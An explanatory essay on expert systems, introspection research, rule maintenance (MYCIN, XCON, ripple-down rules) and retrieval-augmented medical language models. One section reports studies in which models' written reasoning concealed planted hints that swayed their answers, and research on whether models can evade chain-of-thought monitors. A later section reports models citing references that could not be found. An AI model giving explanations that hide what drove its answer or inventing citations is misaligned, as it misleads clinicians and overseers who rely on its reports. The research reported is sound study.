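Another experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, tested the theory more closely. Women read a job applicant's file, in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during the interview. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each judgement. A separate group never saw the file and simply guessed how such details would affect someone. The correlations compare the readers' reports with the real effects and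 with the outsiders' guesses:

| Judgement | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | -0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers' reports were accurate for intelligence, where everyone knows that academic record ought to count, but bore almost no relation to the truth in the other three cases. In all four, they gave much the same answers an outsider would have given. A later reanalysis disputed the statistics and found signs that readers had some access to their reasons, so the table probably understates that access.

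If specialists behave the same way, an engineer who asks a physician why she suspected meningitis may get the textbook's account. That account will often be correct, because medical theories about meningitis are better than shoppers' theories about stockings. But the engineer will have recorded only what a diligent student could have supplied, and missed whatever the specialist adds. Nisbett and Wilson's standard suggests checking whether the physician's account predicts her decisions better than an account from someone who knows only the theory.

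Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the problem was mostly the questions. On their model, people can report what they are attending to, and can still do so for a short time afterwards. If a researcher asks about something they never attended to, they have to guess. In many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson cited, researchers asked people about hypothetical situations, or why they had behaved differently from a group they had never met, which people could not have answered from memory. Reports are much more accurate when people think aloud during a task. In one card-sorting experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

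Sorting cards is very different from diagnosing meningitis, but engineers can use the reply to judge which questions will get trustworthy answers. A physician who talks through a case as she works is reporting what has her attention. When an engineer asks her whether something is always so, she has to generalise from memory, and her answer is a hypothesis to test on cases. Ericsson and Simon also conceded that people report a mental process less fully as repetition makes it automatic, which is the point that matters most for expertise. A more practised physician will leave more out of her commentary, even if everything she says is true.

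### Skill that may not consist of rules

The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made the general point in a phrase that Nisbett and Wilson quote, "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is skill that people use but cannot fully put into words. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, and his brother Stuart, a mathematician there, used this idea to argue against expert systems in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They described five stages of learning. A novice driver follows a rule about what speed to change gear at. An expert no longer uses the rule, because long experience lets her see what to do. If an engineer presses the expert for rules, the brothers argued, she will give the ones she learned as a beginner, and a program built from them will be competent at best.

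In one demonstration, the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read aloud to him. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that fast, expert play needs little deliberate calculation. It does not rule out that a set of rules could play as well, and chess programs later beat even the best human players using methods unlike a master's.

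MYCIN and PUFF count against the prediction about competence, because their rules had matched specialists on narrow tasks. Rules can also be useful without describing how anyone thinks. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, combined 136 studies that compared human judgement with formulas and other fixed procedures. On average, the procedures were about 10 per cent more accurate. But many of the formulas came from data on outcomes, so the result supports using rules more than it supports interviewing experts to get them.

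The Dreyfus brothers' argument still applies when someone turns a patient into a list of facts. MYCIN's judges and prescribers all worked from written summaries, so a physician had already examined the patient and decided what to write down. A nurse who sees at a glance that a child is getting worse may be using the kind of skill the brothers described, and a rule can use that judgment only after somebody has typed it in.

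The sociologist Harry Collins found a similar dependence among physicists. In *The TEA Set* (1974) he followed laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser. He found nobody who had built a working one from published articles alone. Those who succeeded had been in touch with people who already had one. The instructions were correct, but their readers needed know-how that the writers had not thought to include or did not realise they had.

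In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins later distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge, which call for different remedies. Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has spelled it out. Chelation was tacit in this sense in MYCIN, and an engineer could fix that by asking. Some depends on a trained body and senses, as when a technician recognises a gram-negative rod under the microscope. MYCIN relied on the technician for this. A third kind belongs to a community and changes with it, such as the shared sense of how much risk to a child's teeth is acceptable. A program can store the current answer, but someone who takes part in medical life has to notice when it changes.

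### Whose knowledge went into the program?

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe began fieldwork among builders of expert systems in 1986 and reported on it in *Engineering Knowledge* (1993). The engineers she observed talked of extracting and capturing knowledge, as if it were a substance stored in one expert's head. They relied on interviews and seldom watched experts at work. They therefore tended to leave out what a physician gets from colleagues, nurses, records and the routines of a ward, as well as their own part in deciding what counted as knowledge.

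Clancey came to a similar view of his own project. In the old picture, he wrote, knowledge engineers were like priests who received the word from experts and passed it down as commandments to ordinary people. That picture didn't include the idea that a knowledge base could belong to the community of experts and users who would have to live with it. He thought students should also learn who had drawn up a classification of diseases, where it misleads and how doctors settle disagreements about it. A single specialist's name on a rule can hide such disagreements, and the judges of MYCIN's meningitis advice often disagreed with one another.

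Forsythe also helped build a system that explained migraine to patients, described in *New Bottles, Old Wine* (1996). The designers wanted to help patients and had anthropologists on the team to find out what patients needed. Even so, by her account, the system largely presented what neurologists thought patients should know. Patients also have practical knowledge of living with migraine, and questions about it that a neurologist may not consider medical. The designers did not mean to exclude any of this, but they treated the doctor's view of migraine as knowledge and the patient's view as a lack of knowledge that the program should correct.

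Her study shows how such an assumption gets into a program, but does not measure how much the program harmed or helped its users. It suggests that asking more neurologists would not have closed the gap, since they would probably have shared the assumption. It does not mean that patients' knowledge should replace the neurologist's in judging which drugs are safe to combine.

### When a language model explains itself

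Unlike MYCIN, a language model can describe chelation fluently. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not have produced the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using a design much like the stockings experiment. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In the other cases, the reasoning argued for the hinted answer as though the hint had played no part.

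The problem looks smaller without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models contradicted themselves by answering yes to both, often with a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini did this in 13 per cent of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning on, in 0.04 per cent. The two studies measure different things, because Chen and colleagues looked only at answers that a hint had already swayed. Their figures therefore don't show how often models are swayed in ordinary use. Developers have since replaced all these models, and the rates may not hold for current ones.

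Ericsson and Simon's distinction has a rough counterpart in language models. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, found that when a task was too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps, the steps were much more revealing. The model was then using the text to work out the answer. On an easy question it can reach the answer without the text, and the argument it prints may have played no part. Many questions that patients ask are easy for a current model, so a sensible-looking explanation is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

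A patient might write that her chest pain is probably just heartburn, as her husband thinks. If the model agrees and cites only her symptoms, a tester can delete the husband's opinion and ask again to see whether the answer changes. A similar test works for the reasons behind a rule. The tester asks about giving a six-year-old an invented antibiotic that binds strongly to calcium in one version of the question and not at all in the other. If the model cites calcium binding in the first version but advises against the drug in both, calcium binding probably did not determine its advice.

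## How was a large set of rules kept correct?

Even a well-justified rule can cause errors once an engineer adds it to several hundred others. Adding a rule was easy, but according to *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method*, a later paper on building such systems, new rules "invariably affected the prior performance of the system".

### How one rule changes the effect of another

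In the TEIRESIAS demonstration, the user's new rule did not mention Pseudomonas, yet it removed Pseudomonas from the diagnosis by stopping RULE184 from applying. The user wanted that change, but for another patient the same rule might have removed a correct diagnosis.

MYCIN's cutoff of 0.2 meant that a new rule could also have less visible effects. Suppose the existing rules give an organism's family a certainty of 0.18, just too low for rules that depend on the family to apply. An expert then adds a weak rule, with a factor of 0.1, that supports the same family. The certainty rises to 0.18 + 0.1 × (1 - 0.18) = 0.262, and every rule that depends on the family can now apply, including rules the expert may never have read. If one of those rules has a factor of 0.8, it would add about 0.21 to its own conclusion.

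According to the *Knowledge Engineering* chapter of the MYCIN book, an expert sometimes had to know how the program would use a rule before writing it.

### Half the rules changed every year

The best record of what it took to maintain a large set of rules comes from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer. Its VAX computers typically had about 90 components each, and some customers' orders lacked an essential part or included parts that would not work together. John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University built a program called R1, which DEC renamed XCON, to correct the orders and work out where each component should go. DEC had already failed three times with ordinary programming. Bobrow and colleagues explain that this was partly because the engineers found it hard to understand how the pieces of those programs interacted.

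XCON's rules were easier to read but still depended on one another. A typical rule applied at only one stage of the job, such as fitting modules into a box. It might move the program to another stage, such as checking for panel space. An engineer who changed that rule had to know which other rules applied at the next stage.

The first version of XCON had about 750 rules in 1980. Polit, who worked at DEC, writes in *R1 And Beyond* that the company's staff needed about a year, and a great deal of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain it. Most were engineers with no training in artificial intelligence, and none knew the programming language. When DEC added a related program for its sales staff, the XCON team had no time to maintain it, so the company had to train more people, and eventually set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance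 was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

By 1986 DEC had put more than 50 person-years into XCON, which then had about 3,500 rules. Bobrow and colleagues classified 2,500 of the added rules by purpose. Just under 40 per cent were major refinements to the program's knowledge and 10 per cent were minor ones. About 35 per cent dealt with new types of computer, and 15 per cent extended the program to tasks such as laying out cables. Better interviews at the start might have avoided some of the refinements, but they could not have supplied rules for machines and tasks that DEC added later.

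Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language designed to make maintenance easier. According to Wright (1993), the most serious drawback of the approach was the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid.

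DEC kept funding XCON because it configured over 97 per cent of VAX-11 orders, and customers did not pay for a machine until it worked. Staff sorted each complaint into one of five types: a wrong component description, a wrong rule, a missing rule, an error in the order as typed, or confusion by the person complaining. For each of the first four, a particular person was responsible for getting the right information and fixing the system.

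### Comparing rules without running a case

A program can find some faults by comparing the rules with one another. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, described such a checker for ONCOCIN, Stanford's chemotherapy program. It grouped the rules that set the same value in the same context, such as the dose of one drug in one treatment. It then listed every combination of their conditions and marked which rules applied to each. The checker looked for four kinds of fault, shown here with invented rules:

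| Fault | One rule | Another rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | If the blood count is low, give 50% of the dose | If the patient has just had radiation, give 75% | A patient with both gets two different doses |
| Redundancy | If the blood count is low, give 50% | If the blood count is low, halve the dose | An engineer may later change one rule and overlook the other |
| Subsumption | If the blood count is low, give 50% | If the blood count is low and the patient has just had radiation, give 50% | The second rule is unnecessary, or counts the same evidence twice |
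| Missing rule | If the blood count is normal, give 100% | If the blood count is low and the patient has just had radiation, give 50% | A patient with a low count and no radiation gets no dose |

Of these, only conflict is always an error. In ONCOCIN, the first rule to succeed settled the value, so a redundant rule did no immediate harm. In MYCIN, a redundant rule would have counted the same evidence twice. RULE036 and RULE200, an example of subsumption, could do the same. Many combinations that have no rule, such as a pregnant man or an alcoholic infant, do not need one. The checker therefore displayed possible faults and left the decision to the expert.

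In one session, an engineer added one rule for the dose of the drug Cytoxan and deleted another. The rules used three conditions with two values each, which made eight combinations. The checker then found a conflicting pair of rules, a redundant pair, and two combinations that no rule covered. It printed a draft of a missing rule in English, with the dose left blank for the expert to fill in.

While the team was building ONCOCIN, the checker identified missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. Most of the conflicts and redundancies it found came from rules assigned to the wrong context. It once proposed a rule for a meaningless combination of values, and while discussing why the combination made no sense, the team realised that several yes-or-no items were alternative values of a single item. Suwa and colleagues did not report how many errors the checker found, so its benefit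 is hard to measure.

*Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes a later checker, built for Lockheed's expert systems, that also found unnecessary conditions and circular chains of rules, such as "if A, then B" and "if B, then A". But no checker of this kind can detect a rule that is medically wrong but consistent with all the others. The tables also grow quickly, because each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows, so 20 conditions produce more than a million.

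### Running the old cases again

Engineers reran old cases, as the MYCIN team did overnight, to find errors that depended on the whole program. They then judged whether each change in the advice was an improvement. EMYCIN, the version of MYCIN's engine that other teams used with their own rules, could also compare its results with stored correct answers and explain why it had drawn each wrong conclusion and missed the right one.

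Rerunning the library of cases would catch the weak rule that pushed a certainty from 0.18 to 0.262, if a patient in the library had the relevant findings. If a change harms one patient in 500, a library of 200 randomly chosen cases has a 67 per cent chance of containing no such patient. Suwa and colleagues warned that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee a fault-free knowledge base.

### Ripple-down rules

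Ripple-down rules grew out of the maintenance of GARVAN-ES1, a program that added clinical comments to thyroid test reports at the Garvan Institute in Sydney. It was among the first medical expert systems in routine use, and its builders maintained it continuously from 1984 until at least 1989. Compton and Jansen concluded from this work that experts justify why a decision is correct, in a way that suits the context in which they are asked, and never report how they reached it. Difficulties arise when an engineer takes the justification out of that context and stores it as a general rule.

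They proposed storing each rule with its context. The program starts with a default conclusion and goes to work on real cases. When it gets one wrong, four things happen:

1. The expert gives the correct conclusion.
2. The program displays the new case beside the stored case that had prompted the faulty rule.
3. The expert picks at least one feature that separates the new case from the stored one.
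4. The program attaches a new rule at the point of failure, as an exception to the faulty rule, and stores the new case with it.

The expert adds new rules, and nobody edits or deletes the old ones. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) illustrates the method with animals. The first animal croaks and breeds in water. The program has only its default rule, so it draws no conclusion. The expert says the animal is a frog and picks croaking as the reason. The second animal growls, has black spots and suckles its young. The frog rule does not apply, so the expert adds a rule that black spots mean a leopard. The program will try this rule only when the frog rule does not apply.

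The third case croaks, breeds in water, and has black spots and short back legs. The program calls it a frog, but the expert says it is a toad. Compared with the stored frog, it differs in its spots and its legs, and suppose the expert picks the legs. The tree now looks like this:

- Rule 0, always true: no conclusion
  - Rule 1, if it croaks: frog
    - Rule 3, an exception to rule 1, if it has short back legs: toad
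  - Rule 2, tried only if rule 1 fails, if it has black spots: leopard

The program follows the branches and gives the conclusion of the last rule that was true. "Short back legs mean a toad" would be a poor general rule, since dachshunds have them too, but here it applies only to animals that croak. The stored frog is still classified as a frog because it does not have short back legs, and the program never tests rule 3 on the leopard. TEIRESIAS had tried to limit a new rule's scope by suggesting extra conditions, whereas ripple-down rules limit it by the rule's position in the tree.

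A laboratory report often needs several comments, so a later version follows every branch that applies. A new rule might then affect many stored cases. The program shows the expert one of these cases, the expert adds a condition to the rule that excludes it, and they repeat this until the rule no longer applies to any stored case whose conclusions should stay the same. Experts usually need to see only two or three cases. This procedure preserves the conclusions for stored cases, but the rule may still be wrong for patients unlike them.

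### What happened in the pathology laboratories

The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, which interpreted blood chemistry at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, reports that a trainee pathologist built almost all of its roughly 2,000 rules, about 200 of them before the program went into service. PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day, and a pathologist checked them. The hospital stopped using PEIRS because its new information system could not exchange cases with the program.

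Members of the group then founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the method to laboratories. Pathologists learn to write rules in a few days, and the largest knowledge base has about 16,000 rules. Another grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules to it in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year, for a total of at most about 98 hours, or two minutes a rule. Richards reports an average of about one minute a rule, which did not rise as the knowledge bases grew.

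XCON took much more work, at 50 person-years, but the jobs were different. A pathologist who adds a rule has already interpreted the case and noticed what matters, so the two minutes cover only recording the rule. They also exclude connecting the program to the laboratory's computers, which the appendix calls a major issue. XCON had to place computer components whose positions limited where the others could go, whereas one comment on a blood test does not usually alter the next.

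Much of the commercial evidence comes from the company, in which Compton has a small shareholding. Its figures of more than 800 knowledge bases and 28 million patient reports a year show that laboratories find the method useful, but they do not measure how often the reports are wrong. The company also says that over 80 per cent of patient-specific reports go out without a person checking them. This saves labour, but ripple-down rules improve only when someone notices a wrong conclusion. Laboratories can set how much checking each type of report gets, and too little would leave errors unnoticed and the rules uncorrected.

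### What local exceptions cost

An exception fixes only one place in the tree, so an expert may have to enter the same knowledge several times. In another of Richards' examples, one rule identifies frogs by their croak and another by their diet of flies. A toad that croaks and eats flies triggers both rules, so the expert must correct each one. Commercial versions copy the correction automatically.

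The order of the cases matters too. Richards shows that if the expert had seen the toad before the leopard, they would have defined the leopard more carefully, which could have saved a rule. Two laboratories could therefore build different trees from the same patients seen in a different order. But Compton, Preston and colleagues report in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* that, in simulations, trees built by correcting errors in random order were at least as compact and accurate as those a learning program produced from the data.

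Compton and colleagues also explain that basic ripple-down systems give up the rule chaining used in MYCIN and pass through the rules only once. A single pass suits classification, such as choosing a comment for a blood test. Tasks like configuring a computer normally need repeated passes, and in the 1990s the group was still testing how to protect old cases in systems that make them.

### Failure at the edge of the rules

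Expert systems could perform at a specialist's level and then make an absurd mistake on a slightly different case, a problem engineers called brittleness. The classic example, which Compton and colleagues suspect is apocryphal, is a program that diagnoses pregnancy in a man because his laboratory results fit and its rules don't state that only women become pregnant. A trainee who knew less about the hormones would still sense that something was wrong.

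Writing rules for every possible case does not solve the problem, because most combinations of data never occur, and Compton and colleagues found that experts began to speculate when asked about patterns outside their experience. They instead made the program warn about unfamiliar cases. For each path through the rules, the program recorded the values from earlier patients, such as their range of ages, and flagged a new patient for checking if a value fell outside that record. For example, all the earlier patients on the path to the conclusion "pregnant" would have been women, so a man would trigger a warning.

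The group first tested this by rebuilding 600 rules of a medical system by hand. The program warned about every case it got wrong, but it also gave unnecessary warnings on about 40 per cent of cases. In a larger test with simulated experts, the program caught many but not all errors. It checked each value separately, so it could miss an unusual combination. For example, it could miss an 85-year-old taking a particular drug if earlier cases had included patients of that age and patients on that drug, but no patient of that age on that drug.

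Like hand-written rules, statistical methods can be brittle. Researchers at IBM compared ripple-down rules with statistical methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. The methods performed about equally well on addresses from the area that had supplied the training data. On addresses from all over India, the ripple-down rules did much better, presumably because the people who wrote them understood what an address should look like.

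### Maintaining a language model's instructions

A sentence about children's doses in a language model's prompt may also change the model's advice to adults, and the developer has no index like MYCIN's for finding the affected answers. Rerunning old cases is therefore even more important for a prompt than for a rule base. The developer can keep patients' questions with approved answers and rerun them whenever the instructions, the source documents or the model changes. Each case needs more than one run because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a new instruction lowers the rate of correct urgent advice from 98 to 93 per cent, running a case once before the change and once after would show no difference about nine times in ten.

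Checking for conflicts also works, in part, for a language model's instructions. A model might be instructed to tell everyone with chest pain to call an ambulance and to tell people with sore muscles to rest. These instructions conflict for someone who has both. A developer can list the combinations of conditions, as Suwa and colleagues did, and ask a physician what the advice should be in each. This will expose contradictions and gaps in a modest set of clear instructions. It cannot show that the model will follow them, whereas ONCOCIN's engine applied the rules it had.

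The most useful practice to borrow from ripple-down rules is to ask the expert how a failed case differs from a similar one the advisor handled correctly. The answer supplies a condition missing from the instructions, and both cases can go into the test set. But if the developer writes the exception into the prompt, nothing stops the model from applying it to cases it wasn't meant for.

Rules outside the model can restore that confinement. *Paul Compton's home page* describes using ripple-down rules as a wrapper around another system. The other system's conclusion is the default, and an expert adds a rule to override it when it is wrong. In 2023 Guan, Suryanto and colleagues used this approach to improve a machine-learning model of credit risk that had too few training examples of some kinds. Loan applications already come as structured facts, but a language-model advisor would need a reliable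 way to extract the age, symptoms and drugs from a patient's message before any rule could apply. The wrapper would work best where the advice is one of a few options, such as self-care, a doctor's appointment or an ambulance.

To sort complaints about a language model as DEC did, developers would need one more category, for cases where the instruction and the patient's facts were right but the model did not follow the instruction. Rewriting the instruction may fix the case at hand, and the developer can then add that case to the test set. After enough such repairs, the advisor will pass most of its old cases because developers have adjusted the prompt to them. To estimate how it will do with new patients, developers need a second set of cases that nobody has used to revise the prompt.

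## What does retrieving guideline text add to a model's advice?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds passages in a collection of guidelines and adds them to a model's prompt. If a committee changes a recommendation, the developer can replace the guideline document without retraining the model.

### From a question to a cited answer

Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, built a typical system from two German guidelines, one on acute stroke and one on narrowing of the carotid artery in the neck. It works in five steps:

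1. A program splits the guidelines into short passages, which developers call chunks. Vach's team allowed at most 1,024 characters in each and did not break sentences, which gave 770 chunks.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors.
3. When a physician asks a question, the same model turns the question into a vector.
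4. The program compares the question's vector with every chunk's vector and keeps the five closest chunks.
5. The program puts those chunks and the question into the prompt, and the language model writes an answer. Developers often instruct it to cite the passages it used.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question q and a passage p, it is

(q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (3, 4), a chunk at (4, 3) scores 24/25 = 0.96 and a chunk at (5, 0) scores 15/25 = 0.6, so the program ranks the first chunk higher. The calculation doesn't test whether a recommendation applies to the patient.

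An older method, keyword search, scores each chunk by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Vach and colleagues tested both methods on 384 questions. Keyword search put the right chunk among its first five results 82.0 per cent of the time, against 74.7 per cent for the embedding model in their main system. But a language model had written each question from the chunk the search was supposed to find, so the questions probably reused the chunk's words, which would favour keyword search.

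Some systems combine the two kinds of search. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, scored each chunk by adding 1/(60 + rank) from each search. A chunk that comes third in both searches scores 0.0317, slightly more than the 0.0307 for one that comes first in one and tenth in the other. Another model then reordered the best 20 chunks, and the top five went into the prompt.

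### How splitting can lose an exception

Suppose a made-up guideline on bladder infections contains these four sentences:

- Offer women with an uncomplicated bladder infection nitrofurantoin for five days.
- Symptoms usually improve within two days.
- Ask the patient to return if they do not.
- Do not offer the first-choice drug if kidney function is below 45 ml a minute.

If the program reaches its size limit after the second sentence, the recommendation ends up in one chunk and the exception in the next. A physician then asks which antibiotic to give a 72-year-old woman with a bladder infection and a kidney function of 30. The first chunk matches the question well. The second mentions kidney function but neither bladder infections nor nitrofurantoin. Many other chunks in a large collection also mention kidney function, and those may take the remaining places in the prompt. The model then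 recommends nitrofurantoin and cites the guideline accurately, but the advice is wrong for this patient.

Developers often repeat some text from the end of one chunk at the start of the next. Vollmer's team used chunks of about 400 tokens with an overlap of 64. That overlap would probably keep these four sentences together in at least one chunk, but it cannot help if the exception is in another chapter or in a footnote to a table. MYCIN also stored many of its reasons against a drug separately from the reasons for it, but it checked them before recommending any drug, no matter how the physician had described the case.

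### Has the knowledge base come back?

In *Large Language Models and the return of knowledge engineering* (2026), Bellazzi argues that systems like these restore the old separation of knowledge from inference. The documents are the knowledge base, and the language model is a general-purpose inference engine. Choosing the documents is a form of knowledge acquisition, and organising them draws on human expertise. Because the knowledge is outside the model, a hospital can audit, correct and update it. Bellazzi argues that prompts also control what a system does, and thinks that in medicine they should not be left to each user's habits and hunches.

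The argument holds for the documents themselves, since a committee of specialists can read them and remove a page. But a RAG system only partly separates knowledge from the engine. The engine that PUFF took over from MYCIN contained no medical knowledge, whereas the model in a RAG system will still answer medical questions from its training if a developer removes every guideline.

MYCIN looked up the rules that could establish the fact it needed, whereas a RAG system retrieves text that resembles the question, and nothing guarantees that the model's advice will follow that text. So even if a hospital has approved every document in the collection, it still has to check the advice.

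### Errors of retrieval and errors of use

Vach and colleagues wrote 85 questions about their two guidelines and had two specialists grade the answers. GPT-4o-mini answered 20.0 per cent correctly without retrieval and 57.6 per cent with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the four models tested with retrieval, answering 70.6 per cent correctly. Another 10.6 per cent of its answers were wrong, and the rest were inaccurate in ways the specialists thought would not lead to harmful decisions.

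The four models gave 50 wrong answers with retrieval. One of the researchers traced 40 of them to the search, which had missed the relevant text, confused carotid artery surgery with stenting, or returned tables that the conversion from PDF had made unreadable. In eight cases the prompt contained the right text but the model misused it, for example by misreading an age threshold for skull surgery. The other two came from badly phrased questions. He did not trace the causes of the 78 inaccurate answers, which were milder errors, so the proportions might differ for them.

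Tung, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models*, obtained a much higher score on a narrower task. They wrote 44 fictional cases about when a man should have a prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test, a blood test used to look for prostate cancer. Their system searched a 239-page European guideline and a 47-page American one. Over five runs, 95.5 per cent of its answers agreed with at least one guideline. Five junior clinicians scored 62.3 per cent from memory and 74.1 per cent when they could look things up.

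The clinicians averaged 28 seconds a case with reference material and 23 without, so they almost certainly read little of it. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because the team did not test the model without the guidelines. The system included an old-fashioned set of rules that estimated life expectancy and stopped any case the designers had excluded from screening.

On every run, the system got the same 42 of the 44 cases right and the other two wrong. One failure came from the hand-written rules, whose age limit excluded a 72-year-old man with strong risk factors. In the other case, a 55-year-old man had a PSA level of 2.8. A retrieved passage gave the usual threshold as 3.0 and advised repeating the test if the level was moderately raised (up to 10). The model treated 2.8 as moderately raised and recommended a test the man did not need. A rule with the condition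 "PSA is at least 3.0" would not have applied to him.

An engineer can tell these errors apart by checking a log of what went into the prompt. If the needed passage is missing, the engineer should work on the search or the chunks, but a better search will not help if the passage is there and the answer is still wrong.

### Where the evidence gets lost

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) examined each stage from search to answer on a larger scale. They used 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of US medical licensing exams, and broke expert answers down into the facts an adequate reply must include. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,482 judgements about whether the search had found each fact, whether the model had cited the passage containing it, and whether the fact appeared in the answer.

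The search covered a mixed collection of medical texts. Only 21.8 per cent of the top 16 passages contained any of the required facts, and for 31 per cent of the questions, none of the passages did. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the model Llama-3.1-8B used some of them in its answer.

Kim and colleagues compared how many of the required facts each model included without retrieval and with it:

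| Passage supporting the fact | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Found and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Found but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not found | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

In the bottom row, retrieval led the models to leave out facts that they had included when they answered from training alone. A physician would have trouble noticing the omissions, because an answer with a missing warning can still read well. The middle row is harder to interpret, since a model that omits a fact has little reason to cite a passage about it.

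### Citations that do not support the claim

Only 41.3 per cent of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant, and 43.0 per cent of those that Llama-3.1-8B cited. The models also cited references that the search had not supplied, which made up 11.1 per cent of GPT-4o's references and 34.5 per cent of Llama's. The researchers looked for a sample of these unsupplied references and could not confirm the existence of 13.3 per cent of GPT-4o's and 77.2 per cent of Llama's.

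GPT-4o's statements were factual 97.1 per cent of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 95.2 per cent of the time when they cited an irrelevant one. The model had presumably learned most of the facts it paired with irrelevant passages in training, then attached a passage on a similar subject. A reader who follows such a citation cannot confirm the advice, even if it is correct. In one answer, GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used that dose but had not examined its safety.

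Vollmer and colleagues used the more lenient measure of whether an answer's citations pointed to a place in the retrieved text. Depending on the model, 51 to 89 per cent did. Such citations make checking quicker, but somebody still has to read the passage and compare it with the claim and the patient.

### When guidelines conflict or go out of date

The European and American PSA guidelines sometimes recommend different intervals between tests. Tung's team had the system answer from each guideline separately and report both recommendations, which left the physician to choose between them. Mixing the passages in one prompt might have produced a compromise that neither guideline recommends. The junior clinicians generally consulted one document and so would not have seen the disagreement.

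Outdated text is harder to handle because the old and new versions of a recommendation may have almost identical wording and similar scores. If a collection contains both the 1970 warning against giving doxycycline to young children and the later advice that short courses are safe, a search about a six-year-old with suspected Rocky Mountain spotted fever could return either or both. Developers can avoid this by storing a date and version with each chunk and removing text that a newer version replaces.

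That takes continual work, because some organisations no longer wait to revise a whole guideline. *Rethinking Guideline Delivery in Nephrology* (van Kruijsdijk, Pieters and colleagues, 2026) reports that the international kidney organisation KDIGO is updating its 2021 guideline on glomerular diseases chapter by chapter. The review *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* lists version control and performance after guideline updates among the things developers should test before live use. Vach, Tung and Vollmer all used fixed documents, so their scores do not show whether a model's advice would change when the guideline did.

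### Putting whole guidelines in the prompt

Some models can now take in hundreds of pages at once, so a developer can avoid splitting the text into small chunks. Google did this with AMIE, its research system for medical conversations. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) extended AMIE from diagnosis to treatment over several visits.

The team's collection had 627 guideline documents totalling about 10.5 million tokens, but their Gemini model could accept only 2 million, so the system still has to search for relevant documents. It writes up to five queries, compares them with titles and short abstracts, and places whole guidelines in the prompt, about six on average. The model then analyses the patient, sets goals, and drafts four plans, which it merges into one. Its output is constrained so that each plan has a fixed structure and correctly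 formatted citations, but this does not ensure that the cited guideline supports the recommendation.

If the prompt included the whole bladder-infection guideline, the model would have both the recommendation and the kidney exception. It could still overlook the exception among hundreds of pages, and the prompt would not include a warning from a seventh guideline that the search left out.

Palepu and colleagues compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians in Canada and India on 100 scenarios. Actors played the patients by text chat over three visits, and both AMIE and the physicians could consult the guidelines. Specialists who did not know which plans came from AMIE judged that its treatments followed the guidelines in 89 per cent of first visits, compared with 75 per cent for the physicians. By the third visit, the figures were 93 and 81 per cent. The specialists also rated AMIE's overall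 plan as appropriate more often at the first visit (88 against 74 per cent), but the difference was not significant at later visits. The study was published in *Nature* in June 2026, and the team thinks AMIE needs more work before it is ready for clinical care (Nature Asia, 2026).

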